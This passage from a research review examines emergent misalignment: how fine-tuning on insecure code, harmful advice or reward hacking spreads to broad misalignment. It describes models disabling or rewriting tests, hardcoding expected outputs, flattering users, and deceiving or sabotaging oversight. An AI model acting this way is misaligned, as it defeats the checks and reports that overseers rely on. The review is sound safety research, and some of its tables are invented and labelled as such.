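Some evidence from training supports this explanation. Zhang and colleagues cite Anna Soligo and others, who found that models reach general misalignment more easily than misalignment confined to one topic. In Zhang and colleagues' own experiments, models usually behaved worse outside the training topic as their training loss fell. They tried several learning-rate schedules while training a model on risky financial advice, but none produced the narrow behaviour without the broad one. On 320 questions, the best-behaved run scored only about two points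 higher, on a scale of 100, than a run that had learned the financial advice less well.

Schreiber and Goldstein are more hopeful, and regard emergent misalignment as a result of training for too long. In the cases where misalignment appeared, models had on average learned 93% of the insecure coding skill before the misalignment became detectable.

The two findings may be compatible. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe advice or flattery in one domain and measured how often the behaviour appeared there and in other domains. The two rates were related by

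Φ⁻¹(rate elsewhere) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(rate in the training domain)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the probit function, which maps 16% to about −1, 50% to 0 and 84% to about 1, and stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. The slope β measures how quickly the behaviour spreads as the model learns it, and α sets the starting level.

Suppose α is −1 and β is 0.6. These values are invented, but the slope is within the range that Mukherjee and colleagues found.

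| Rate in the training domain | Rate elsewhere |
|---|---|
| 10% | 4% |
| 50% | 16% |
| 90% | 41% |
| 99% | 65% |

The last nine points gained in the training domain bring another 24 points elsewhere. Misalignment that seems to appear suddenly, after a model has mastered its task, could be part of a similarly steady relationship. This is only a possible explanation, because Schreiber and Goldstein measured coding skill, not the rate of a behaviour.

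For each pair of domains, the five models fell on roughly the same line. Mukherjee and colleagues found that a line fitted to four models typically explained 67% of the variation in the fifth for unsafe advice and 94% for flattery. Training for longer or at a different learning rate mostly moved a model along the line, but restricting training to a few layers could change the slope. From medical to DIY advice, the slope was 0.63 when training changed only the first three layers and 0.37 when it changed only the last three. So broad misalignment does not have to increase at a fixed rate as a model learns the narrow behaviour, even though Zhang and colleagues' schedules made little difference.

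Flattery was about as common in new domains as in the training domain. A theory of how behaviours spread therefore has to explain why spread varies between behaviours as well as between domains.

### Cheating that takes a new form

Reward hacking is a natural place to look for structural transfer because many forms of it share the same structure, in which a model earns reward without doing the intended task. For example, it can write a program that passes its tests without solving the problem, or give an answer that pleases a user without being true.

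In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models to exploit weaknesses in a learned reward. One exploit was code gaming, such as writing the expected test results directly into a program. Another was flattery, which here meant abandoning a correct answer when the user disagreed. Training on code gaming raised the rate of flattery from 36.2% to 58.7%, and training on flattery raised the rate of code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%.

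These changes are large, given how little the tasks have in common on the surface. But the starting rates come from the model before this training, and reinforcement learning on code might itself make a model more sycophantic. A better comparison would be a copy trained the same way for just as long without learning to cheat.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies a habit of cheating that began almost by accident. The model is given an arithmetic puzzle, such as using 1, 3 and 8 once each to make 24. It writes its answer in one file, and a second file contains the test. The model can pass by solving the puzzle or by rewriting the test to accept any answer.

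The researchers first trained models on about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, about 1.2% of which cheated. They then used reinforcement learning that rewarded passing the test. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up cheating on 96% of the puzzles, almost always by disabling the test. When they removed the cheating solutions from the first stage, the model's cheating rate stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning.

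Next, Khalifa and colleagues gave the trained models HumanEval, an ordinary programming benchmark, and showed them up to three of the tests for each problem. Among solutions that passed these visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 3% in the original model to 38% in the trained one for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The trained models now copied expected results from the tests into their programs. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a disposition to exploit the reward rather than just one technique.

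The AI monitor that identified cheating on HumanEval looked only for copied or fixed answers, so it could have detected the habit only in that form. The percentages count only solutions that passed the visible tests, so they would also rise if a model cheated no more than before but solved fewer problems honestly. But a fall in honest solutions probably isn't the main explanation for the increase. If Qwen2.5-Coder-7B had cheated on 4 of 100 passing solutions and still cheated on 4, its honest passes would have had to fall from 96 to about 6 to produce a rate of 41%. Penalizing cheating on the arithmetic puzzles also reduced Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's rate on HumanEval from 38% to 15%, which suggests that the habit itself had transferred.

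The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes several studies in which practising easy forms of gaming made models more likely to exploit evaluators later. However, Wang and colleagues found that models that had learned to hack real coding tasks showed more deception and sabotage of oversight but no broad misalignment.

### The case for personas

One explanation for this spread is that the model learns to play a different character, or persona. Pretraining text contains many kinds of speaker, and someone who gives dangerously bad advice about cars may also give bad advice about money. If further training makes the model more likely to play such a character, its behaviour could change on every topic.

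Wang and colleagues looked for personas inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal vectors into simpler components called features. They compared the features before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, and a "toxic persona" feature was among those that became more active. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Some reasoning models rewarded for bad answers also mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

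In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found related features in four openly available models. They searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This fits the idea that the characters come from pretraining, although the features could also represent harmful content more generally.

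Nadaf tried to identify a persona before any harmful training. He gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the same answers twice, once with the speaker described as reckless and once as careful. For each of four unrelated domains, the differences between the model's internal vectors in the two cases gave a set of directions. These sets overlapped by 0.51, where 1 would mean they were identical and chance would give about 0.0008.

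Blocking the shared directions during fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while blocking the same number of random directions had no effect. Adding the shared directions to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. The second result is more convincing, because blocking the directions also stopped the model from learning to give bad advice in the training domain, so there was no bad behaviour to spread to other domains.

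A persona can also carry harmless habits. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained 120 models on behaviours such as mentioning goblins, flattering users or exploiting coding tests, each under one of 15 system prompts (standing instructions, such as to be a helpful assistant). They measured how much more often the behaviour appeared under the training prompt than under others. The further the model was from its default persona under the training prompt, the more the behaviour was confined to that prompt, with a correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

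To test whether closeness was a cause, Zhao and colleagues first trained a model to respond to a playful prompt in the same way as it did by default. When the model then learned flattery under the playful prompt, flattery was only 5.6 points more common there than elsewhere, compared with 26.0 points without the earlier training. For goblins, the gap shrank only from 61.9 to 51.3 points. Personas thus seem to affect how far a habit spreads, but Zhao and colleagues varied system prompts rather than subjects, so we can't tell from their results whether a habit learned in medicine would spread to law.

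A good persona also doesn't guarantee good behaviour. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), researchers trained a model's character before rewarding it for hacking coding tasks, and the model still learned to hack them.

### Closeness to the training data

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that the rate of harmful answers differed between topics close to the training data and topics far from it. If a model had simply become an evil character, the two rates should have been about the same.

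The researchers took 822 user prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Before fine-tuning, they recorded the model's internal vector for each prompt and calculated its distance from the average vector of the training prompts:

distance = 1 − cosine similarity

The distance is 0 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. Another model rated the harmfulness of each answer from 0 to 100. After fine-tuning, in 12 combinations of models and training sets, prompts farther from the training data tended to receive less harmful answers. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 would mean that harmfulness always fell as distance increased. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was only −0.07.

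This is good evidence that misalignment spreads unevenly and that the original model's vectors help predict where it will spread. But the figure is based on averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, so predictions for single prompts are probably less accurate. It also comes from the layer with the strongest correlation in each case, although the pattern appeared in many layers. For the three training sets of advice, the prompts closer to the training data tended to be open-ended, which also leaves more room for a harmful answer. Open-endedness did not explain the result for insecure code.

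Zhang and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. Fine-tuning changed the internal vectors for test prompts and training prompts in more similar ways when the two sets of vectors overlapped more beforehand. In the middle of the network, this overlap accounted for about 84% of the variation in how similar the changes were, while overlap with random directions accounted for about 3%. The relationship was much weaker in the last layer and when the researchers averaged over all the words in a prompt.

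Distance between vectors is not the same as difference in meaning. When Li, Dai and colleagues rewrote training data, such as bad medical advice, as code without changing its content, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. Adding a random token to a question also changed how harmful the answers were, and vector distance did not reliably predict these changes.

A similar contrast appears without training. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) put eight pieces of harmful financial advice in a model's prompt. About 31% of the model's answers to other questions were misaligned when the advice was presented as examples of how the assistant had answered, compared with fewer than 1% when the same content was presented as documents. Closeness in meaning cannot explain this difference. Only the examples may indicate what kind of assistant the model should be, or they may look more like the situation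 in which it has to answer.

Li, Dai and colleagues also argue directly against the persona explanation. When they told four models to act evil, the harmfulness of the answers had almost no correlation with distance on average (−0.08), compared with −0.75 after fine-tuning on insecure code. But that average combines opposite results, including −0.66 for Olmo, about as strong as after fine-tuning, and +0.69 for Gemma.

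Their other evidence is harder to reconcile with a single evil persona. In Olmo, the internal direction associated with misalignment after training on bad medical advice had almost no similarity to the direction after training on insecure code (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%. Nadaf found directions shared between code and other domains, but in a different model and before fine-tuning.

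The two explanations may be partly compatible. A persona could be more active the more a prompt resembles the training data, which would produce the pattern that Li, Dai and colleagues found. Their results are stronger evidence against a complete change of character than against a partial one.

### Alike in structure, distant in meaning

Suppose a model has learned from insecure code to hide flaws from people who rely on its work. Someone then asks it to translate a lease from a language they can't read. The subject is far from programming, but the structure is the same because the user again relies on work they can't check. The table shows how much harmful behaviour each explanation, taken alone, predicts for this request and two others.

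| What the model carries over | Translate a lease (same structure, distant meaning) | Suggest a board game (different structure, distant meaning) | Explain a known security flaw (different structure, close meaning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A relational pattern | Much | Little | Little |
| A persona | Much | Much | Much |
| Behaviour tied to closeness in meaning | Little | Little | Much |

A relational pattern alone cannot explain the original experiment. The model sometimes gave a harmful answer when asked what it would do as ruler of the world, although someone asking that is not relying on work with a hidden flaw. A persona explains such answers more easily, but explaining why they become less common further from the training domain requires an additional assumption.

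The prediction from distance depends on how researchers measure distance. Qwen3.5-27B grouped colored-grid puzzles by operation in its later layers, and a model might similarly place the lease near the insecure code because both involve someone who can't check the work. Their vectors would then be close, and Li, Dai and colleagues' method would predict much more harm than the difference in subject suggests. Zhang and colleagues' results lead to the same prediction, because the two requests would overlap inside the model before training. A fair comparison would need a measure of meaning that doesn't come from the model's own vectors, such as people's ratings of how similar the subjects are.

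The spread between code gaming and flattery is the closest existing case to the lease example. The two tasks have very different subjects but share a structure, so the result fits a relational pattern better than closeness in meaning. It fits a persona equally well, since a character who cheats on tests might also flatter people. To distinguish these two explanations, Beigi and colleagues would have needed a third task, as far from code as flattery is, in which a dishonest character could misbehave but had no evaluator to fool.

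## Do models that transfer better also generalize goals in more unintended ways?

No published study appears to have tested this directly. A direct test would score the same group of models on both structural transfer and how widely they pursue unintended goals. So far, researchers have mostly measured the two on different models. In November 2026, *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* compared five models on letter-sequence analogies, and Domingues and colleagues ranked eight models by how easily narrow training made them broadly misaligned. Only Qwen3.8-27B was in both studies, so together they can't show whether the two scores are correlated.

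The second score, for goal misgeneralization, is hard to obtain. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review from October, lists a single weak positive result for it and calls the property poorly defined.

The indirect evidence therefore comes mostly from emergent misalignment. It is relevant to three hypotheses: that better transfer spreads wrong goals, that better transfer helps a model find the intended goal, and that general ability explains any link between transfer and goal generalization.

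### Are larger models more prone to emergent misalignment?

Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that transfer better also generalize goals in more unintended ways. They trained one copy of each of 13 models on insecure code and another on secure code, then had both copies complete 240 sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote "end the friendship", while the copy trained on insecure code described hunting the person down with a gun. Another model scored each completion from 0 to 10 for alignment, and Schreiber and Goldstein measured emergent misalignment as the gap between the two copies' average scores.

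This gap correlated with the number of weights in the model, with r = 0.67. To see how precise that is, we can convert r to a scale on which its error is roughly normal:

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)) = ½ ln(1.67/0.33) ≈ 0.81

The standard error of z is 1/√(13 − 3), or about 0.32, so the 95% interval for z runs from 0.19 to 1.43. Converting back gives a correlation between about 0.19 and 0.89, so the true relationship could be weak or very strong. This range is probably too narrow, because the formula treats the models as independent, but several belong to the same family.

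The largest models account for most of the correlation. Of the 12 openly available models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed a significant gap in both training runs, and each has more than 200 billion weights. Among the nine models with 120 billion weights or fewer, the correlation between size and average gap is only about 0.3, which is compatible with no relationship in so small a group.

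Models of the same size could also differ greatly, as these pairs show.

| Model | Weights | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 1.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70 billion | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 30 billion | 0.3 |

Prior instruction tuning doesn't explain these differences, because the base model had the smaller gap in the DeepSeek pair but the larger gap in the other two pairs.

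The correlation was stronger, at 0.90, when Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 of the models on reckless medical advice. The same calculation gives a range of 0.67 to 0.97. But all 12 models became misaligned this time, including one with 4 billion weights, so any threshold at 200 billion weights seems to apply to insecure code and not to emergent misalignment in general.

A 2025 study by Craig Dickson found the opposite tendency. Schreiber and Goldstein report that among its models, which had 1 to 32 billion parameters, the larger ones were less misaligned (correlation −0.63, p = 0.07). These figures imply a sample of about nine models and a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.91 to 0.06. Schreiber and Goldstein think the results are compatible, because misalignment was rare in Dickson's models and may rise only at much larger sizes. They may be right, but if misalignment depended on a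 transfer ability that improved gradually with size, we would expect some sign of the increase among smaller models too.

*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) did find a steady increase among smaller models. Six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights trained repeatedly on their own responses to harmful requests, with a fixed cue, "Excellent", as extra information. The larger the model, the more its misalignment rose. The paper attributes this to larger models' greater ability to learn from what is in the prompt, which is closer to transfer than size is. However, the smaller of the six complied with more harmful requests from the start, so they had less room to get worse. The experiment also measured compliance with harmful requests, not whether a goal spread to unrelated situations.

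### The EMERGE ranking

Domingues and colleagues built their benchmark, EMERGE, partly because earlier studies differed in their questions, judges and training settings. They used the same procedure to fine-tune eight models on each of 13 datasets. They measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattery and discrimination, and excluded test questions from the same domain as the training data.

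For each kind of misbehaviour, the score is

(rate after training − rate before training) / (1 − rate before training)

For example, a model whose rate of deception rises from 20% to 60% scores 0.5, because the rate rose by 40 of a possible 80 points. The table shows the average score over all behaviours and datasets.

| Model | Weights | EMERGE score |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 14 billion | 0.565 |
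| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 billion | 0.306 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 0.236 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 12 billion | 0.220 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 4 billion | 0.217 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 0.197 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 31 billion | 0.079 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 0.001 |

The correlation between size and score in this table is about −0.06. With eight models, the 95% range is roughly −0.7 to 0.7, so there could be a real relationship in either direction. None of the models is large enough to test whether something changes above 200 billion weights.

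The two most recently released models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, were the least susceptible. If newer models also transfer structure better, this would count against the idea that transfer spreads wrong goals. But newer models differ in many other ways, including their safety training. Qwen3.8-27B may also have been less susceptible because the fine-tuning may have had less effect on it than on the other models. The researchers used LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights, and in this model it changed the attention mechanism in only 16 of the 64 layers.

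Ministral's high score is also uncertain. Fine-tuning lowered its scores on ordinary tests of ability by 6.7 points on average, so some of its bad answers may reflect lost skill. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run, and Schreiber and Goldstein found that a second run could change whether a model became misaligned.

The choice of training data may affect misbehaviour more than the choice of model. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, fine-tuned 17 models on up to 32 datasets and recorded which of 16 kinds of misbehaviour increased. In the data they used to build their forecasts, the dataset explained 33% of the variation and the model 19%, while 40% came from particular combinations of model and dataset or from noise. The five most capable models showed an increase in 22% of cases, compared with 25% for the 12 weaker ones. The two groups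 were fine-tuned on different datasets, so the comparison isn't clean, but it gives no sign that more capable models misbehave in more ways.

### How much each model has learned

A larger model may also generalize a bad habit more widely simply because it has learned the habit more thoroughly. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during training to see when misalignment appeared. For each run that ended in misalignment, they looked for the last copy whose answers were not significantly worse than those of a copy trained on secure code.

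In the seven such runs on insecure code, these copies had already learned 75% to 100% of the coding skill, averaging 93%. In five of the seven, stopping early would have kept at least 90% of the skill. Models can therefore learn the narrow behaviour without showing much of the broad one, at least for a while. GPT-4o's developer doesn't provide intermediate copies, so the researchers instead cut the learning rate to 3% of its default. The model kept 97.7% of the skill, and its gap shrank from 2.38 points to 0.56.

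One finding weakens the case for early stopping. When prompts told the models to be malicious or evil, or to write insecure code, an early-stopped copy of Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43% to 48% of the time. The rate was 52% to 53% for the fully trained copy and 21% to 27% for the copy trained on secure code. In this model, the broad tendency toward misalignment had apparently formed before it showed in ordinary answers. In DeepSeek-V3.1, however, the early-stopped copy behaved more like the one trained on secure code.

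The other finding is that, with the medical data, misalignment appeared after about 39% of training progress on average, and no model could reach 90% without it. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that reckless advice to patients is much closer than insecure code to the test's questions about harm and safety. This fits the evidence from Li, Dai and colleagues that misalignment is worse for prompts close to the training data, but it doesn't fit the idea that misalignment spreads equally to everything with the same structure.

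The models' truthfulness followed a different pattern. Schreiber and Goldstein tested it with TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. In 11 of the 13 runs where truthfulness fell, it fell only after the model had learned nearly all of the coding skill. In the other two, it fell almost immediately, when DeepSeek-V3.1-Base had learned only 6% of the skill and Llama-3.1-70B had learned none. The researchers suggest that a model can learn something general first, such as "be deceptive", and produce insecure code as a special case.

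We might expect a model that abstracts readily to go wrong in this way. But in a second run on the same data, each of these two models learned the coding skill first. If a readiness to abstract caused the problem, it wasn't a stable property of either model.

Differences in how much each model learned also complicate every comparison by size. The five models that Mukherjee and colleagues studied had 7 to 14 billion weights and fell near a shared line, so one model may look more broadly misaligned than another only because it learned more and moved further along that line. The slope is a fairer measure of how readily a habit spreads, and it sometimes differs between models. For the spread from unsafe advice on extreme sports to medical advice, OLMo-3-7B had a slope of 0.16, while the other four ranged from 0.39 to 0.66. A study of goal generalization could compare such slopes with transfer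 scores.

### Why size is a poor stand-in for transfer

Even a firm correlation between size and misalignment would say little about transfer. Suppose that size has a correlation of a with transfer ability and b with misalignment. The correlation between transfer ability and misalignment can then be anywhere in the range

ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

If we take b as 0.67 and assume a fairly strong a of 0.7, the correlation between transfer and misalignment could be anywhere from −0.06 to 1.00. So even if larger models are better at transfer and more prone to misalignment, the two could be unrelated, because the models that transfer unusually well for their size might not be the ones that misbehave unusually often. For b = 0.67, a would have to be above 0.74 to guarantee a positive correlation.

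Nobody knows what *a* is. Small artificial networks did not get steadily better at analogy as they got wider. The same pretrained model can do well or badly on a transfer test depending on how much it can write before answering.

The number of weights is an ambiguous measure of size. Large models such as DeepSeek-V3.1 use only some of their weights for each token, but Schreiber and Goldstein counted all of them. For GPT-4o, they relied on an outside estimate of 200 billion. Larger models also tend to know more and follow instructions better. A correlation with size therefore fits equally well whether transfer spreads wrong goals or general ability causes both the transfer and the wrong goals.

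### Do metaphors carry misalignment between domains?

An experiment that changed how easily a model transfers without changing its size would be much more informative. Hu, Shu and colleagues (2026) came closest to this in *Metaphors are a Source of Cross-Domain Misalignment of Large Reasoning Models*. They suspected that metaphors help misalignment cross between domains, because metaphors describe one domain in terms of another. Their example is the word "bypass", which describes a route around a physical obstacle. A model that learns from medical text to "bypass" a safeguard may then help someone evade a security control.

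In the first experiment, models were trained on 42,700 poems before being fine-tuned on harmful advice unrelated to the poems. The table shows the percentage of seriously misaligned answers outside the domain of the advice.

| Model and test | Without poetry | With poetry |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, TruthfulQA | 13.5% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, security | 24.5% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, legal | 23.8% | 60.4% |
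| DeepSeek-R1-8B, TruthfulQA | 34.5% | 49.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, security | 7.0% | 16.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, medical | 24.4% | 33.8% |

These differences are large, but the comparison models had no additional pretraining. Training on 42,700 news articles might have had a similar effect, for example by weakening the models' earlier safety training.

To isolate the effect of the metaphors in the poems, the researchers repeated the DeepSeek experiment with them masked. The rate on security questions was 12.9%, compared with 7.0% without poetry and 16.4% with full poetry. On medical questions, it was 28.5%, compared with 24.4% without poetry and 33.8% with full poetry. Masked poetry therefore produced 63% of the increase from full poetry on security questions and 44% on medical ones.

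Some of the remaining effect may come from metaphors that were left unmasked. The language model used to identify metaphors found only 45% of them in a standard test. About half of the passages it marked were not metaphors, so the mask also removed other material. There was no version of the poems with random words masked, so the part of the effect that disappeared may not be due to metaphor.

The second experiment had a better control. The researchers fine-tuned models on harmful medical advice after masking either the metaphors or the same number of random tokens.

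| Model and test | Random tokens masked | Metaphors masked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, security | 47.1% | 28.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, legal | 28.0% | 19.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, TruthfulQA | 18.3% | 15.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, security | 37.0% | 35.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, legal | 47.0% | 44.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, TruthfulQA | 50.8% | 46.0% |

Masking metaphors lowered misalignment in every case, although most of the differences were small. Grading errors probably don't explain the reduction. When people checked a sample, they found that the grading model had wrongly marked answers as seriously misaligned more often for the model trained without metaphors (11.1% against 2.9%), which would make the reduction look smaller.

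It is less clear that the masked words mattered because they were metaphors. Metaphors are usually content words, while random masking often removes words like "the" and "of", so the model may have learned less of the harmful advice when metaphors were masked. Qwen3-32B trained for 20 passes through the data and DeepSeek-R1-8B for 10. The amount of learning matters, since in a separate sweep Qwen3-32B's rate of misaligned answers to security questions rose from 2.3% after one pass to 47.1% after 20. Ruling out this explanation would require comparing models that give harmful medical advice equally often.

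Even if the metaphors were responsible for the misalignment, structural transfer may not be the reason. To understand a fresh metaphor, such as an atom as a solar system, a reader has to match one set of relations to another. But the instructions for finding metaphors also included ordinary expressions such as "feeling really down" and "valuable work", which a model can treat as another meaning of a familiar word. Similarly, "bypass" is the same word in medical and security text. Masking it removes both a shared surface feature and a shared relation, so the experiment cannot tell which was responsible for the misalignment. Replacing each metaphor with a plain description of the same relation would help separate the two, but the researchers decided against this because a paraphrase can also change the meaning or tone.

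Hu and colleagues also conclude that larger models are more sensitive to metaphors. On the legal questions, masking metaphors reduced misaligned answers by 8.7 percentage points in Qwen3-32B and by 2.6 in Qwen3-8B. But the smaller model gave fewer misaligned answers to begin with, and the relative reductions were much closer, at 31% and 20%.

### One process behind true and false conclusions

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalization or Hallucination?* that when models draw conclusions from what they learn in training, a single process of associating concepts produces both sound inferences and false beliefs. If so, it may be impossible to strengthen one without the other.

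They fine-tuned five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on facts about invented people. In one version, the facts included where everyone lived, but the language spoken by only a fifth of them. If Alice lives in Paris and speaks French, and Raul lives in Paris, a model should infer that Raul speaks French. Other versions used associations that made no sense, such as pairing a person's country with a programming language. After training on people who live in France and code in Java, a model might conclude that Raul, who also lives in France, codes in Java.

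The models tended to draw both kinds of conclusion, even from about four examples of each association. The table shows the average number of wrong answers that a model rated as more likely than the expected one. Guessing would give about 4.5. The last column is the average over four senseless or false associations.

| Model | City and language | False associations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.00 | 0.65 |
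| OLMo-7B | 0.07 | 0.87 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.00 | 0.88 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.00 | 1.50 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.13 | 2.35 |

To explain this, Huang and colleagues analyzed a network with a single layer. They proved that its training favours solutions with a small nuclear norm, a measure of a matrix's complexity that is low when its rows follow a common pattern. A tiny example conveys the idea. Give Alice and Raul a row each, with one column for "lives in Paris" and one for "speaks French", and write 1 for yes:

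| | Lives in Paris | Speaks French |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 1 |
| Raul | 1 | x |

For x up to 1, the nuclear norm of this table is √(3 + x² + 2(1 − x)). It falls from about 2.24 at x = 0 to 2 at x = 1, so the simplest way to fill the gap is to conclude that Raul speaks French. The calculation would be the same if the second column were "codes in Java", because it doesn't depend on whether the association makes sense.

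A goal might spread in the same way. If a model learns that the speaker in its training data writes insecure code and is also an assistant, the simplest solution may be to make the assistant careless or malicious in everything it does. Xu and colleagues, whose theory of analogy also relies on shared properties, warn that people could use such mechanisms to steer a model's behaviour through its training data. But both papers' experiments are about facts, such as Raul coding in Java, and neither shows that goals form by the same process.

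Of the evidence here, the table comes closest to the missing comparison between models, because it scores each model on both good and bad transfer. Qwen-2-7B scored lowest on both, as we would expect if a single process produced both kinds of transfer. This is very weak evidence, though, because the table covers only five models and three of them scored perfectly on the true association.

The table also supports a more hopeful view, since every model learned the true association better than the average false one. The researchers think this is because the true association agreed with what the models had already learned in pretraining. Knowledge of the world may therefore help select among the patterns that fit a model's training data, even if the process that finds the patterns is the same.

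### Could better abstraction lead to the intended goal?

Developers usually choose training examples because they illustrate the intended goal. Accidental regularities, such as the coin in CoinRun always being on the right during training, are often features of the setting. A system that abstracts away from the setting should therefore be more likely to find the intended goal, especially if it has learned a lot about people. On this view, goal misgeneralization is a failure of abstraction, and the CoinRun agent moved right instead of seeking the coin because it had not learned what coins are for.

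Hu and colleagues used examples of good medical advice to correct a misaligned Qwen3-32B. With ten examples, the correction was less effective when they masked the metaphors in the advice than when they masked random tokens. After metaphor masking, 24.5% of the model's answers to 200 questions in other domains were still critically misaligned, compared with 16.5% after random masking. With 50 and 100 examples, the difference was 2 points or less, which could easily be chance. If metaphors do help behaviour transfer across domains, they seem to help good behaviour as well as bad.

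Good behaviour can also spread to distant subjects without any attention to metaphor. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (Tagade, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4.1 became misaligned after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences, averaging 0.49 on four tests where higher scores are worse. Further training on 2,000 examples of correct financial or medical advice, which has little to do with aesthetic taste, lowered the average to between 0.05 and 0.08, close to the original model's 0.03.

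However, training on general-knowledge questions worked about as well, as did training the model to distinguish its own summaries from another model's. It is hard to see how a model could infer the goal of being helpful and honest from a task like that. The additional training may instead have restored a character the model already had.

Tagade and colleagues propose that emergent misalignment is a breakdown of the model's usual character rather than the adoption of a new, evil one. After harmful fine-tuning, most of their models gave many different answers to "Who are you?" and often failed to name their true developer. Their ability to recognize their own writing usually fell to about chance. When the researchers trained models on the recognition task with random labels, harmful fine-tuning made them even more misaligned. One exception to the pattern was GPT-4.1, which mostly described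 itself correctly after training on insecure code. If this account is right, differences between models in emergent misalignment may reflect how stable their characters are and have little to do with transfer.

Emergent misalignment is also an unfair test of whether abstraction leads to the intended goal, because the training examples show an assistant writing insecure code or endangering patients rather than pursuing that goal. A model that infers that the assistant is malicious or careless has found a reasonable explanation of its data, and better abstraction might lead it to that explanation sooner. In CoinRun, the intended goal fits every training example, but so does another goal.

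For language models, the nearest equivalent to CoinRun is the experiment in which the right answer was always option A. The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly avoided that shortcut, as the hopeful view predicts, but Llama 3.1 8B did not. The experiment did not measure structural transfer, and the larger Qwen models may have avoided the shortcut just because they were better at mathematics.

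## What would a direct test of the link require?

A direct test would measure structural transfer and the spread of an unintended goal in the same models. Most of the parts needed for this test already exist.

One part comes from *Understanding and Controlling LLM Generalization*, a research agenda that AI safety researcher Daniel Tan posted on the forum LessWrong in November 2025. Its central question is which policies a model tends to learn by default when several achieve similar loss (error on the training data). Tan argues that developers can't train a model on every situation it will meet, and that they may struggle to train away reward hacking or scheming, in which a model hides its real aims, by looking only at behaviour. A tendency to learn aligned policies by default would therefore be a useful fallback.

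Tan proposes measuring such tendencies by pairing a narrow training signal with a test of some broader trait, as in emergent misalignment. Researchers could use many such pairs to profile a model and see how changes to its training affect the profile.

One of the two people who replied to the post thought that existing research on "inductive bias", a network's preference for some solutions over others, dealt with much simpler properties than scheming. Tan agreed, and wants to study more complex tendencies directly. Tan also suggested that a model learns a policy more easily if it starts out predisposed to it. The other commenter asked how to make training against scheming generalize further, and whether that training would work better if it came before the reinforcement learning that encourages scheming.

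Tan's agenda doesn't include a measure of structural transfer, so a direct test would have to add one.

### A proposed experiment: the mistaken auditor

This experiment is a new proposal that nobody has run. A model answers questions about a company's accounts. An auditor gives an opinion in each prompt and then grades the answer. In training, the auditor is always right, so "give the correct answer" and "agree with whoever is grading" earn the same reward. In testing, the auditor is sometimes wrong, for example by counting a bank loan as income. As in Brown and Young's mazes, the test shows which goal the model pursues when the two conflict.

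The same test can then use gardening questions in which an examiner wrongly believes that potatoes are bulbs. In other questions, the mistaken person is a neighbour who has no say in the grade. Those questions still contain a wrong opinion, but they lack the relation that led to agreement being rewarded in training.

This table shows invented results. Each figure is the increase, in percentage points, in how often the model repeats the mistake.

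| | Accounts | Gardening |
|---|---|---|
| The mistaken person grades the answer | 60 (shares structure and meaning) | 30 (shares structure only) |
| The mistaken person does not grade it | 20 (shares meaning only) | 10 (shares neither) |

The goal-spread score is 30 − 10 = 20 points. Subtracting the 10 removes the effect of any general habit of repeating opinions. Researchers should use only questions that the model answers correctly when nobody gives an opinion, so that ignorance can't explain the mistakes.

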